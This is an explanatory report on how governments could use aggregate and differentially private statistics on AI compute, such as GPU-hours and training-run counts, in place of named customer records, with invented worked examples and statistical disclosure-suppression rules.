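# Aggregate and Differentially Private Statistics on Large-Scale AI Compute Use

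## What statistics on AI compute are and why they might replace customer records

Compute statistics are totals and counts that describe how much computing power AI developers use, without naming the developers. One figure might be the total chip-hours that a country's cloud companies sold for AI training in a quarter. Another might be the number of very large models that developers trained in that quarter. Governments could ask cloud companies for figures like these instead of records on each customer.

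### Compute and its units

"Compute" is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that somebody has to house and power. Developers use compute first to train a model, which means letting it learn from a large body of data, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model.

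The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok-3 at about 5 × 10^26. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

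Sellers of compute use a different unit, the GPU-hour: one AI chip in use for one hour. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Customers often pay by the chip-hour, so the seller has to keep track of it anyway. Converting one unit into the other takes two more numbers, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed that the run really attains:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × top speed per second × share attained

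Suppose a chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second and a run attains 40% of that. Each GPU-hour then yields about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes some 35 million GPU-hours. A faster chip needs fewer hours for the same run, so a GPU-hour total that mixes chip types is a poor guide to FLOP unless the seller also reports which chips it counted.

A compute provider is a company that rents out or operates large numbers of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses this term instead of "cloud company" because the term includes firms such as Meta that run their chips mainly for themselves. The wider definition matters for statistics because a total of rented chips alone would leave out some of the largest users.

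### Why governments want to see large-scale use

More training compute tends to produce more capable models, so compute is a rough early sign of what developers will be able to build. Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" to mean a government's ability to know who is developing advanced AI and on what scale. They want it for forecasting, detecting rule violations, and supporting agreements between states. As a warning, they cite the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure in the United States to build more of its own. Large, opaque investments in compute could feed similar suspicion.

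Without data from providers, public counts of large AI models are incomplete. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but could not rule out. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list also excludes models that have not been announced.

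AI companies have since disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish training duration, dataset size or parameter counts for several of their largest systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, lists training compute among the topics they are most opaque about.

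Uncertainty about the current number of models also makes forecasts less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a range of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. An agency deciding how many inspectors to hire would plan very differently for the low and high ends of either range. A count from the providers would give forecasts a known starting point, though future growth would still be uncertain.

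### Customer records and three harms

Most proposals for closing this gap rely on named records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a scheme modeled on banking, in which providers check who their large customers are, keep records, and report to the government any customers that match a "high-risk" profile. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring cloud firms to reveal the names and IP addresses of foreign customers (Fortune, 2024).

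Such records can expose trade secrets. A competitor or foreign government that knows how much compute went into a model can estimate how much it would have to spend to build something similar. Sastry and colleagues point out that some AI companies limit such details to a select group of employees. A regulator that gathered them from every company would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and an official who left for a job at a competing firm could also do damage.

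Another harm is the surveillance of customers. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* objected that providers might have to spy on companies with which they have conflicts of interest. For example, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to report a start-up that bought computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to build a rival to ChatGPT. The Harvard law journal article *Compute Monitoring* argues that American privacy protection may be weaker for usage metrics than for encrypted content, under the doctrine that people keep fewer rights over information they have handed to a third party. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that law-abiding foreign customers might move to a provider outside the United States.

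Finally, AI developers could learn how much their competitors are training, and cloud companies could learn how much their rivals are selling. Replacing names with totals does not remove this risk, because when a total covers only a few firms, each can subtract its own figure to get the combined figure for the others.

### Totals in place of names

There is no standard text on using aggregate statistics instead of customer records. The closest is a short passage in which Heim and colleagues recommend "aggregated and anonymized compute usage statistics" as a way to follow trends in AI development and demand for compute without breaching companies' confidentiality. They are interested in questions such as the "compute divide", the gap between those who can afford large-scale computing and those who cannot. Replacing records with statistics goes further than they propose, since they also want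 providers to keep named records so that authorities can identify customers and trace the source of an accident.

An older precedent comes from cloud operators. *Revealing the Unseen* (Turk, Varia and Kellaris, 2017) proposed that the Massachusetts Open Cloud, an academic provider, publish how busy its machines were, after randomly altering the figures to protect its customers. The figures were meant to help customers pick a good machine and researchers repeat experiments under known conditions. The paper did not address AI oversight, but the problem of protecting customers is much the same.

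The proposal has two versions, which differ in who reads the figures. Providers could publish totals themselves, but the protection would then have to hold against every reader, including competitors and foreign intelligence services. Or providers could submit totals in confidence to a government agency. The agency could work with finer detail, but providers would have to trust its security and the laws restricting its use of the data. Providers could also do both, giving the agency detailed figures and the public a coarser table.

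Statistical agencies already work this way with other businesses, collecting confidential returns from firms and publishing tables. Each number in a table is a cell, and the firms whose data enter it are its contributors. Adding up firms' data protects confidentiality less than it appears to. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2017) describes a mathematical result, developed from 2003 onward, that "overly accurate estimates of too many statistics can completely destroy privacy".

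### An invented example

Everything that follows uses one example with invented companies and figures. Six customers rent AI chips from three providers and use 1,000 million GPU-hours for training in one quarter, roughly what 460,000 chips deliver running day and night.

| Customer (invented) | Provider | GPU-hours for training, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | A | 600 |
| Customer 2 | B | 250 |
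| Customer 3 | C | 80 |
| Customer 4 | A | 40 |
| Customer 5 | B | 20 |
| Customer 6 | C | 10 |
| All customers | A: 640, B: 270, C: 90 | 1,000 |

A second invented table counts the training runs of the same quarter by size.

| Size of training run, in FLOP (invented) | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 40 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 6 |
| Above 10^27 | 1 |

The first table holds magnitudes and the second holds counts. Adding or removing one training run changes a count by one, however large the run, but removing Customer 1 cuts the total from 1 billion GPU-hours to 400 million. The invented market is deliberately lopsided to reflect Epoch AI's finding that a few models near the frontier use very large amounts of compute while many others use far less.

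### From billing record to published figure

Each statistic is computed from billing records. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already record what type of hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, and customers can hardly falsify either. The provider also knows the customer's name and payment details. It normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data, so the bill alone does not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users. Network traffic helps distinguish the two, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby.

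Researchers have built software for this kind of sorting. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data center, where hardware and software vary more, and they think even a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator. In a total of GPU-hours, errors in classifying small jobs partly cancel out, but misclassifying the largest run changes the last cell of the second table from 1 to 0.

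Counting runs also requires a rule for what counts as one run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. An agency would need a similar rule, and all providers would have to apply it the same way. If a customer split one run between two providers, each would see a smaller run, so the count by size would be wrong, although the total GPU-hours would still be correct.

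Next, each provider adds up its own customers. Provider A gets 640. It learns nothing new from the sum, and it doesn't have to share its customers' names outside the company.

Somebody then has to add 640, 270 and 90. If an agency does this, it sees how much each provider sold. It may also be able to infer what individual customers rent. For example, an official who knows that Provider A has only two training customers, and that the smaller one rents about 40, can work out that the larger one rents about 600. Providers can avoid this by using cryptography to compute the sum without showing their figures to each other or the agency. *Penrose* (2025) describes a related system, built to help chip designers, in which one small server gathers usage profiles from 100,000 GPUs and combines them under encryption. But cryptography can't hide what can be worked out from the total. Once Provider A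 sees the total of 1,000, it can subtract its own 640 and learn that its two rivals sold 360 between them.

For that reason the joint total needs protection before release. The agency can withhold a cell (suppression), publish less detail, such as a range (coarsening), or alter the figures at random (noise infusion). Differential privacy is a form of noise infusion that puts a mathematical limit on what any published result can reveal about one run, customer or provider. If the agency adds the noise to the finished total, it still sees each provider's exact figure. If each provider adds noise before sending its figure, the agency never sees an exact one, but the total then contains noise from three sources instead of one.

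After release, anyone can combine the total with what they already know, including last quarter's total. Turk and colleagues worried about this in their own cloud, because when only one customer changes its usage, the change in the total equals that customer's change. If the next exact total were 1,100 million GPU-hours and the trade press had reported that only Customer 3 was expanding, readers could conclude that Customer 3's usage had risen by 100 million GPU-hours. A competitor that knew Customer 3's old figure of 80 million would then know the new one too.

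## Which questions totals can answer and which records they need

An agency needs to decide what it wants to know before it chooses how to protect the answer. A regulator of large-scale AI would probably ask how many very large training runs there are, how fast compute use is growing, how runs are distributed by size, what share of compute the biggest users account for, and how much goes to foreign customers. Each question requires a different statistic, and some statistics require far more detailed records than others.

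| Question | Statistic | Records needed | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many runs exceed a given size? | Count of runs above a threshold | FLOP of each run, joined across providers | Wrong FLOP for runs near the threshold |
| How fast is use growing? | This year's total divided by last year's | GPU-hours by chip type | Changes in which firms report |
| How do runs divide by size? | Counts in tenfold bands | FLOP of each run, joined across providers | Wrong FLOP near the edge of a band |
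| How concentrated is use? | Largest customers' share of GPU-hours | GPU-hours of each customer, joined across providers | Developers missing from the total |
| How much do foreign customers use? | Their share of GPU-hours | Verified owner of each customer | Customers that hide their owner |

Growth is the easiest to measure, because an error that stays the same percentage from year to year cancels out. If providers miss a fifth of all training in both years, the ratio of the two totals is still right. But a survey that covers 80% of the market one year and 90% the next will show growth of 12.5% even if compute use stayed the same. That error is small compared with the real trend. Epoch AI bases its projections on the compute of the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year, or about 46% a quarter.

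A count above a threshold is more delicate. The invented market has 47 runs above 10^25 FLOP, 7 above 10^26 and 1 above 10^27, so the count falls about sevenfold for every tenfold step in size. Roughly, then:

number of runs above T is proportional to T^(−0.83)

If providers overestimate the compute of every run by a factor of k, the count of runs above a threshold rises by a factor of k^0.83. An 18% overestimate raises the count above 10^26 from 7 to 8. An overestimate by a factor of 2.2, the average error when Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, raises it to 13 or 14. Random errors also raise the count, because more runs lie just below the threshold than just above it.

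How much error a count can tolerate depends on its use. Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, and even a count that is off by a factor of two would rule out one end of that range. But an agency checking whether there were 7 runs when developers had declared 6 would need an exact count.

Measuring concentration among customers requires each customer's usage, which can't be worked out from provider totals. In the invented market, Customer 1 uses 60% of the GPU-hours. If it rented half of them from Provider A and half from Provider B, and nobody linked the two accounts, the largest customer would appear to use only 30%.

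The foreign share depends on what makes a customer foreign, such as its billing address, where its staff log in from or who ultimately owns it. Suppose that foreign companies own Customers 3 and 5, which together use 10% of the total. If Customer 3 pays through a domestic subsidiary and the provider doesn't check who owns that subsidiary, the published share is 2%. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the identity data that providers collect, and they point to the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients to trace a company's ultimate owner. The provider therefore needs the same identity checks whether it reports only total foreign use or a list of foreign customers.

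### What a provider can see

Besides billing records, providers usually have data on power consumption and traffic between machines, which they need to keep a cluster working properly. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. In six interviews with commercial providers, Heim and colleagues found that providers often already use such technical data to improve their service.

A provider can estimate FLOP by converting GPU-hours with an assumed share of top speed, or by using measurements, such as counters inside the chip that record how many instructions it has carried out. The first method is simpler, but its result depends heavily on the assumed share. Heim and colleagues use 34% in one worked example, while the invented chip attained 40%. A run estimated at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP with the 34% share would be estimated at about 1.06 × 10^26 with the 40% share, which is above the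 threshold.

Both methods give an upper limit on the size of any single run, since a customer may have used its chips for several things. The limit is still useful. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million GPU-hours on the invented chip, and only Customers 1 to 4 rented that much during the quarter. An agency could tell from billing records alone, without knowing what anyone was computing, that at most four customers did a run of that size within the quarter and inside one account.

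To count actual runs, the provider has to separate training from inference. In training, many chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates, while inference needs much less traffic between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute on AI risk, supports this distinction with simple experiments and identifies better distributed training methods as the main threat to it. Power consumption is another clue, because it rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this pattern in simulated power readings for a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

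Suppose a classifier had exactly these error rates for whole jobs, and a provider applied it to 50 large training runs and 1,000 large inference jobs. It would recognize 48 of the runs and mistake 10 inference jobs for training, so the provider would report 58. An agency that knew the error rates and the number of jobs could correct the count:

(58 − 0.01 × 1,050) ÷ (0.96 − 0.01) = 50

In practice, chance would shift the answer by a few runs, and the agency would need error rates from real data centers, which may well be higher than those from simulations. The correction also does not help identify which 10 jobs the classifier got wrong.

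### Missing runs and double counting

Suppose a seventh developer in the invented market used 500 million GPU-hours on its own cluster, which a survey of rentals would miss. The true total would be 1,500 million, and Customer 1's share would be 40% instead of 60%. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover such companies, so that developers can't avoid the rules by calling their use internal. But internal use produces no invoices, so the agency would have to rely on logs from the software that assigns chips to jobs. A national survey also misses domestic developers' runs abroad.

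Resale can instead inflate the total by counting the same hours twice. If Provider B leased all its chips from Provider A, both might report the same 270 million GPU-hours, and the total would come to 1,270 million. The agency can prevent this by having only the company that deals with the final customer report the hours. But if that company is a foreign reseller that the agency can't compel to report, the hours won't be counted at all.

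Splitting a run among providers distorts the counts in two bands. If a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers, each provider sees a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table then shows 43 runs in the lowest band instead of 40, and 5 in the middle band instead of 6.

A run can also be split between two quarters, and if it uses 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in each, it doesn't reach 10^26 in either. If the agency counts each run at its full size in the quarter it ends, providers have to keep a record of every run from one quarter to the next. The agency would also have to decide how to treat runs that crash and restart and runs that developers abandon, because different choices can give very different counts from the same logs.

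Even a perfect count of finished models would leave out most research compute. Final training runs take up only a minority of developers' spending on research compute, according to a March 2026 newsletter headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which cites evidence from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers. A total of GPU-hours would include the rest. A rise in that total without a rise in the number of models might only mean that developers were running more experiments.

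### Finding split runs

A developer can deliberately split a run to stay under a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split bank transfers. This tactic is called compute structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect it.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Each provider records the chips, hours and network traffic of every job and knows who its customers are. It reports large jobs to the other providers or to a central body, using a customer identifier in place of a name. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They would be satisfied if evasion were still possible but took three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

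Their method first checks each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above any one of them counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, because a split run may consist of many small pieces. The method then adds up one customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, or side by side while exchanging a lot of data. An inspector looks into the customer if the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

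Seferis and Fist ran no experiment. Their main argument is that a disguise can only add activity. A customer can add fake internet traffic to a training run but can't reduce the operations the training needs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the whole defense fails if customers can make training look like something else to their host. This seems too strong for the first check, since a large enough job exceeds a limit whatever it looks like. The objection does apply to the next step, deciding which of the flagged jobs were training.

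The method would flag many jobs. Doing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or some 1,300 of the invented chips. The smallest customer in the invented market used 10 million GPU-hours in the quarter, which kept more than 4,500 chips busy. The method would therefore flag all six customers, including any that only served users. That may be acceptable if inspectors have only a few large companies to visit, but until they have visited, the flags are weak evidence of the number of runs.

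Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model separately, with almost no exchange of data. Researchers have already cut the traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic in a frontier run.

The method joins jobs by customer, which can't be done with provider totals because they don't show which jobs belong together. To correct a count for split runs, someone has to combine job-level records from every provider under common identifiers. Leaving out names protects customers only a little, because anyone who sees that one identifier used 600 million of 1,000 million GPU-hours can probably guess the company.

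### What companies must report

The United States came closest to collecting such records under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the order called for reports from developers on their largest training runs, from owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, and from providers whose foreign customers trained models with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, working at 34% of its top speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 34 days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting for developers and cluster owners. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

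The separate January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers has not filled the gap. In June 2026, American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy. Congress has been debating the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), if the Commerce Department issued rules under it, providers would have to check that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Egan had argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that governments can control rented computing more precisely than exported chips. Either approach would give providers better data on who owns their customers, which would be needed to produce a statistic on foreign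 use.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or when they know that it will. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that the Commission classes as systemic risks. The list can miss models whose developers fail to notify the Commission and models that never reach the European market. It could also become long, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

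California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Under both laws, this threshold determines which developers have duties such as reporting serious safety incidents, but neither law requires compute providers to report GPU-hours or training runs. EU energy rules require data centers to report some figures. Heim and colleagues list items such as power use and data traffic among them, but nothing on AI training.

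### Counting from outside

Without reports from providers, the main public substitute is Epoch AI's count, which relies on what developers have disclosed. In the best case, a developer publishes the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the amount of training text. The usual estimate of training compute is then six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). In other cases, Epoch multiplies the speed of the chips by the length of training, or estimates compute from a published cost.

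To estimate a model's compute from test scores, Epoch AI compares the model with others whose compute it knows and takes the median estimate across the tests. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimate was 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2 and about two-thirds of the true figure for Llama 3.1-405B. The method doesn't work for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering.

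Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and rated nine of the estimates as high-precision. It included eight others without an estimate, based on their performance and their developers' resources. Only two models had estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, with a high-precision figure, and Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. The public count above 10^26 was therefore one or two, plus any of the eight models without estimates that also exceeded that threshold.

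Coverage is worse for models further from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably did.

The list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. Epoch's wider database of AI models grades its estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and estimates with the lowest grade may rest on partial hardware details, test scores or leaks. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP has that grade, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. When the developer of a closed model publishes neither its size nor its training time, the model's database entry might not show whether it is above or below a threshold.

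Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) announced estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates are better suited to studying how concentrated compute is than to counting runs. A related Epoch AI analysis concluded that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so a survey of those developers alone would miss most of it.

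## Withholding figures that one or two firms dominate

An agency that has collected every provider's GPU-hours can't always publish the total, because each contributor can subtract its own figure to estimate what the others reported. In the invented market, Customer 2 could work out that Customer 1 used at most 750 million hours for training, when the true figure was 600 million. Agencies that publish business statistics test each cell in a table for this kind of inference and leave unsafe cells blank, a practice called primary suppression.

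The tests for dominance are decades older than large-scale AI. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) sets out the main tests for US agencies. It deals with firms that report their own sales or output. A compute total, however, has two sets of contributors, the providers that report it and the customers whose use they report, so an agency would have to test the total separately for each set.

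### Counting firms and measuring their shares

The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. If a cell has only two, each can subtract its own figure from the cell's total and get the other's exactly. The invented total passes, with six customers and exactly three providers. The training hours of foreign customers fail because only Customers 3 and 5 are foreign.

A minimum number doesn't take size into account. If three firms used 980, 10 and 10, either small firm could subtract its own 10 and put the largest at no more than 990, which is only 1% too high. Agencies therefore also use dominance rules, written (n,k). Let T be the cell total and x₁, x₂ and so on the contributions from largest to smallest. The agency withholds the cell if

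x₁ + … + xₙ > (k ÷ 100) × T

Under a (2,80) rule, the agency withholds the invented total because the top two customers hold 85% of it. The Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service used a limit of 60% for a single firm. Customer 1 has exactly 60%, which is enough to withhold the total under the committee's wording of the rule ("k percent or more").

With n = 1, the rule guards against an outsider who uses the published total as an upper limit on the largest firm's figure. With n = 2, it also guards against the second-largest firm. According to the committee, agencies choose an n larger than the number of firms they expect to pool their data.

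Dominance rules are easy to explain, but they measure the risk only roughly. Suppose two cells each total 1,000, and the top two firms hold 85% of each. In the first cell they have 425 each, and in the second they have 800 and 50. By subtracting its own figure from the total, the second firm can put an upper limit on the first firm's figure that is 35% too high in the first cell but only 19% too high in the second. An agency with a (2,80) rule would withhold both cells, even though the risk differs.

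### What the second-largest firm can work out

The p-percent rule measures this error directly. It assumes that every firm already knows any other firm's figure to within 100%, which means it knows only that the figure lies between zero and twice its true value. The second-largest firm then makes its estimate in three steps:

1. It subtracts its own figure from the published total: 1,000 − 250 = 750.
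2. It estimates the combined use of the smaller firms. Their true figure is 150, so it knows only that they used between 0 and 300.
3. It subtracts that range from 750 and concludes that Customer 1 used between 450 and 750.

Both limits are 150 away from the true 600, an error of 25%. In general the possible error equals the combined contribution of everyone below the top two. The agency withholds the cell if that error is less than p percent of the largest contribution:

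T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The remainder is 150. The agency publishes the total at p = 10, which requires a remainder of at least 60, but withholds it at p = 30, which requires at least 180.

Testing this one attack is enough, because no other firm can make a closer estimate. Customer 3 can estimate Customer 1 only to within 53%, and Customer 1 can estimate Customer 2 only to within 60%.

Competitors often know more about each other than the p-percent rule assumes. The pq rule lets the agency set this prior knowledge at q percent, and the cell is unsafe if

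(q ÷ 100) × (T − x₁ − x₂) < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

If Customer 2 knows the combined use of the smaller firms to within 50%, it can place Customer 1's use between 525 and 675, an error of 12.5%. If it knows their use to within 20%, the error falls to 5% and the total fails even at p = 10. At q = 100 the two rules are identical. In *Practical Considerations in Applying the pq-Rule for Primary Disclosure Suppressions*, written at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, O'Malley and Ernst (2007) concede that q is usually neither constant nor measurable. For AI compute, setting q would mean judging how much rivals learn from the press, company filings and outside estimates such as Epoch AI's.

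The committee prefers the p-percent and pq rules to dominance rules because they protect firms more consistently. According to its conversion table, an agency that sets p to 33.3 withholds every cell it would withhold under a (1,75) or a (2,85.7) dominance rule, plus some that would pass both. The invented total is one of these additional cells, with 60% coming from the largest firm and 85% from the largest two combined.

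Agencies may announce which rule they use, but the committee advises them to keep the values of p, q and k secret. Suppose an agency ensures that nobody can estimate a blank cell to within 20%, and a reader works out from the rest of the table that the cell lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows the 20% threshold, they can conclude that the figure is exactly 100.

### Linked accounts and well-informed providers

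Firms may also share what they know. If Customers 2 and 3 pooled their figures, they could estimate Customer 1's figure to within 12% instead of 25%. The p-percent rule can allow for this by leaving the coalition's figures out of the remainder. But O'Malley and Ernst warn that if an agency assumes any firms might collude, it will withhold far too many cells when firms differ greatly in size. Agencies usually compromise by treating all of a company's sites as a single contributor and assuming that separate companies don't collude.

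For compute, this means linking a customer's accounts across providers. If Customer 1 split its hours equally between two providers and the agency missed the link, the two largest contributions would appear to be 300 each and the remainder 400, so the total would pass easily even at p = 30. But Customer 2 could still estimate Customer 1's hours as accurately as before.

Providers can also estimate a customer's usage, and the standard rules don't cover this because they assume that each firm knows only its own figure. Provider B knows the usage of both its customers, 270 million GPU-hours in all, so it can estimate Customer 1's usage to within 22%, slightly better than Customer 2 can. An agency that protects customers would therefore have to run the p-percent test from the viewpoint of each provider as well as the second-largest customer.

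Sampling would do little to protect the largest firms. When an agency surveys only some firms, outsiders can't be sure which ones are in the total, and O'Malley and Ernst show how to count this uncertainty as protection. But an agency measuring large-scale compute would surely include every big provider. If one refused to answer and the agency estimated its figure instead, an accurate estimate could still expose the provider.

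### Withholding further cells

An agency that withholds one figure often has to withhold a second, because readers could otherwise work out the first by subtraction. Suppose customers in the invented market also used 2,000 million GPU-hours for inference. If the agency withholds the training figure but publishes 2,000 million for inference and 3,000 million for both, anyone can subtract to get 1,000 million for training. To prevent this, the agency must also withhold either the inference figure or the total, which is called complementary suppression. Readers then no longer learn how compute divides between training and inference.

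In larger tables the agency has more choice. The next table splits the same hours among three invented regions.

| GPU-hours, in millions (invented) | North | South | West | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inference | 900 | 600 | 500 | 2,000 |
| All uses | 1,600 | 800 | 600 | 3,000 |

Suppose only the figure for training in the North is unsafe, and the agency wants to publish all the totals. Any row or column with one blank then needs a second, so the agency has to hide four figures, those for training and inference in the North and in one other region.

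Blanking the West would withhold smaller figures than blanking the South, but it would protect the North's training figure less. A reader could subtract the South's 200 from the training total and learn that the North and West used 800 together. The West used no more than 600 for all purposes, so training in the North must lie between 200 and 800, and the upper limit is only 14% above the true 700. If the agency wants at least 20% of uncertainty in each direction, it has to blank the South instead, which widens the range to between 100 and 900. It then withholds four of the six inner cells and the regional detail on 2,400 of the 3,000 million GPU-hours to protect one figure.

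The agency must also check the sums that readers can get by subtraction. With the South's figure withheld, readers can still work out that the North and South together used 900 for training. If one customer dominated that sum, the agency would have disclosed an unsafe figure, even though the figure doesn't appear in the table.

The US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for choosing the extra blanks since the 1970s. It usually relies on linear programming, a method that minimizes a quantity chosen by the agency while satisfying a set of equations and limits. Minimizing the sum of the withheld values tends to blank many small cells. The agency can instead minimize the number of blanks or avoid withholding the figures that users want most. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that programs protect one unsafe cell at a time, so they usually withhold more than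 necessary and analysts have to adjust the result by hand.

Counts of training runs raise a similar problem. The committee says that agencies generally don't treat counts of businesses as sensitive, because so much about businesses is public, but the existence of an unannounced training run may well be secret. An agency that required three developers per cell would withhold the invented count of 1 run above 10^27 FLOP and either the 6 in the next band or the total of 47. Even then, if the agency normally printed zeros, readers could infer from the blank that at least one such run had happened.

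### Concentration at a real provider

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips for AI, has earned most of its revenue from a few customers. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, Microsoft accounted for about 67% of revenue that year, and no other customer reached 10%. The top two customers accounted for 77% in 2024, and the top three for 73% in 2023.

CoreWeave's revenue has since become less concentrated. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an investment blog post, draws on the company's quarterly filings for the later shares. The three largest customers brought in 36%, 26% and 10% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, the top two brought in 30% and 24%, and no other customer reached 10%. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3,661 million for the third quarter, so its largest customer paid about $1.1 billion. At Nebius, another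 AI computing company, the largest customer's share was 33%.

The quarterly filings identify customers by letter, and Sean warns that a letter may stand for a different company from one filing to the next, but readers can sometimes still work out who a customer is. One customer accounted for 70% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, or about $2.5 billion. That was roughly half of the full year's revenue of some $5 billion, so the customer must have been Microsoft, the only one above 10% for the year. Companies disclose these shares for investors, although a statistical agency would try to hide them. The disclosures also give competitors prior knowledge, which is a reason to use the pq rule with a low q.

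The next table applies the rules to these shares, treating each as a cell with customers as contributors, and compares them with the invented market.

| Cell | Largest, second and remainder | Error of the second firm's estimate | (2,80) rule | p = 10 | p = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented training total, by customer | 600, 250, 150 | 25% | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| Invented training total, by provider | 640, 270, 90 | 14% | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
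| Invented foreign training | 80, 20, 0 | 0% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| CoreWeave revenue, 2025 | 67%, under 10%, over 23% | At least 34% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| CoreWeave revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 30%, 24%, 46% | 153% | Publish | Publish | Publish |

CoreWeave's 2025 revenue passes these three tests even though Microsoft accounted for 67% of it, because no other customer was large enough to estimate Microsoft's share closely. The 2025 figure would fail the Economic Research Service's 60% limit. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 passes comfortably.

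Revenue is only a rough guide to GPU-hours for training, because it includes inference and other services, and large customers may pay less per hour. Some of the chips Microsoft rented may also have served its own cloud customers. One provider's customer list also doesn't show how concentrated the national market is. CoreWeave expected OpenAI and Meta to become significant customers after they committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion and $14.2 billion, respectively, through 2031. If the same few companies are also the largest customers of other providers, a national total could be more concentrated than CoreWeave's revenue.

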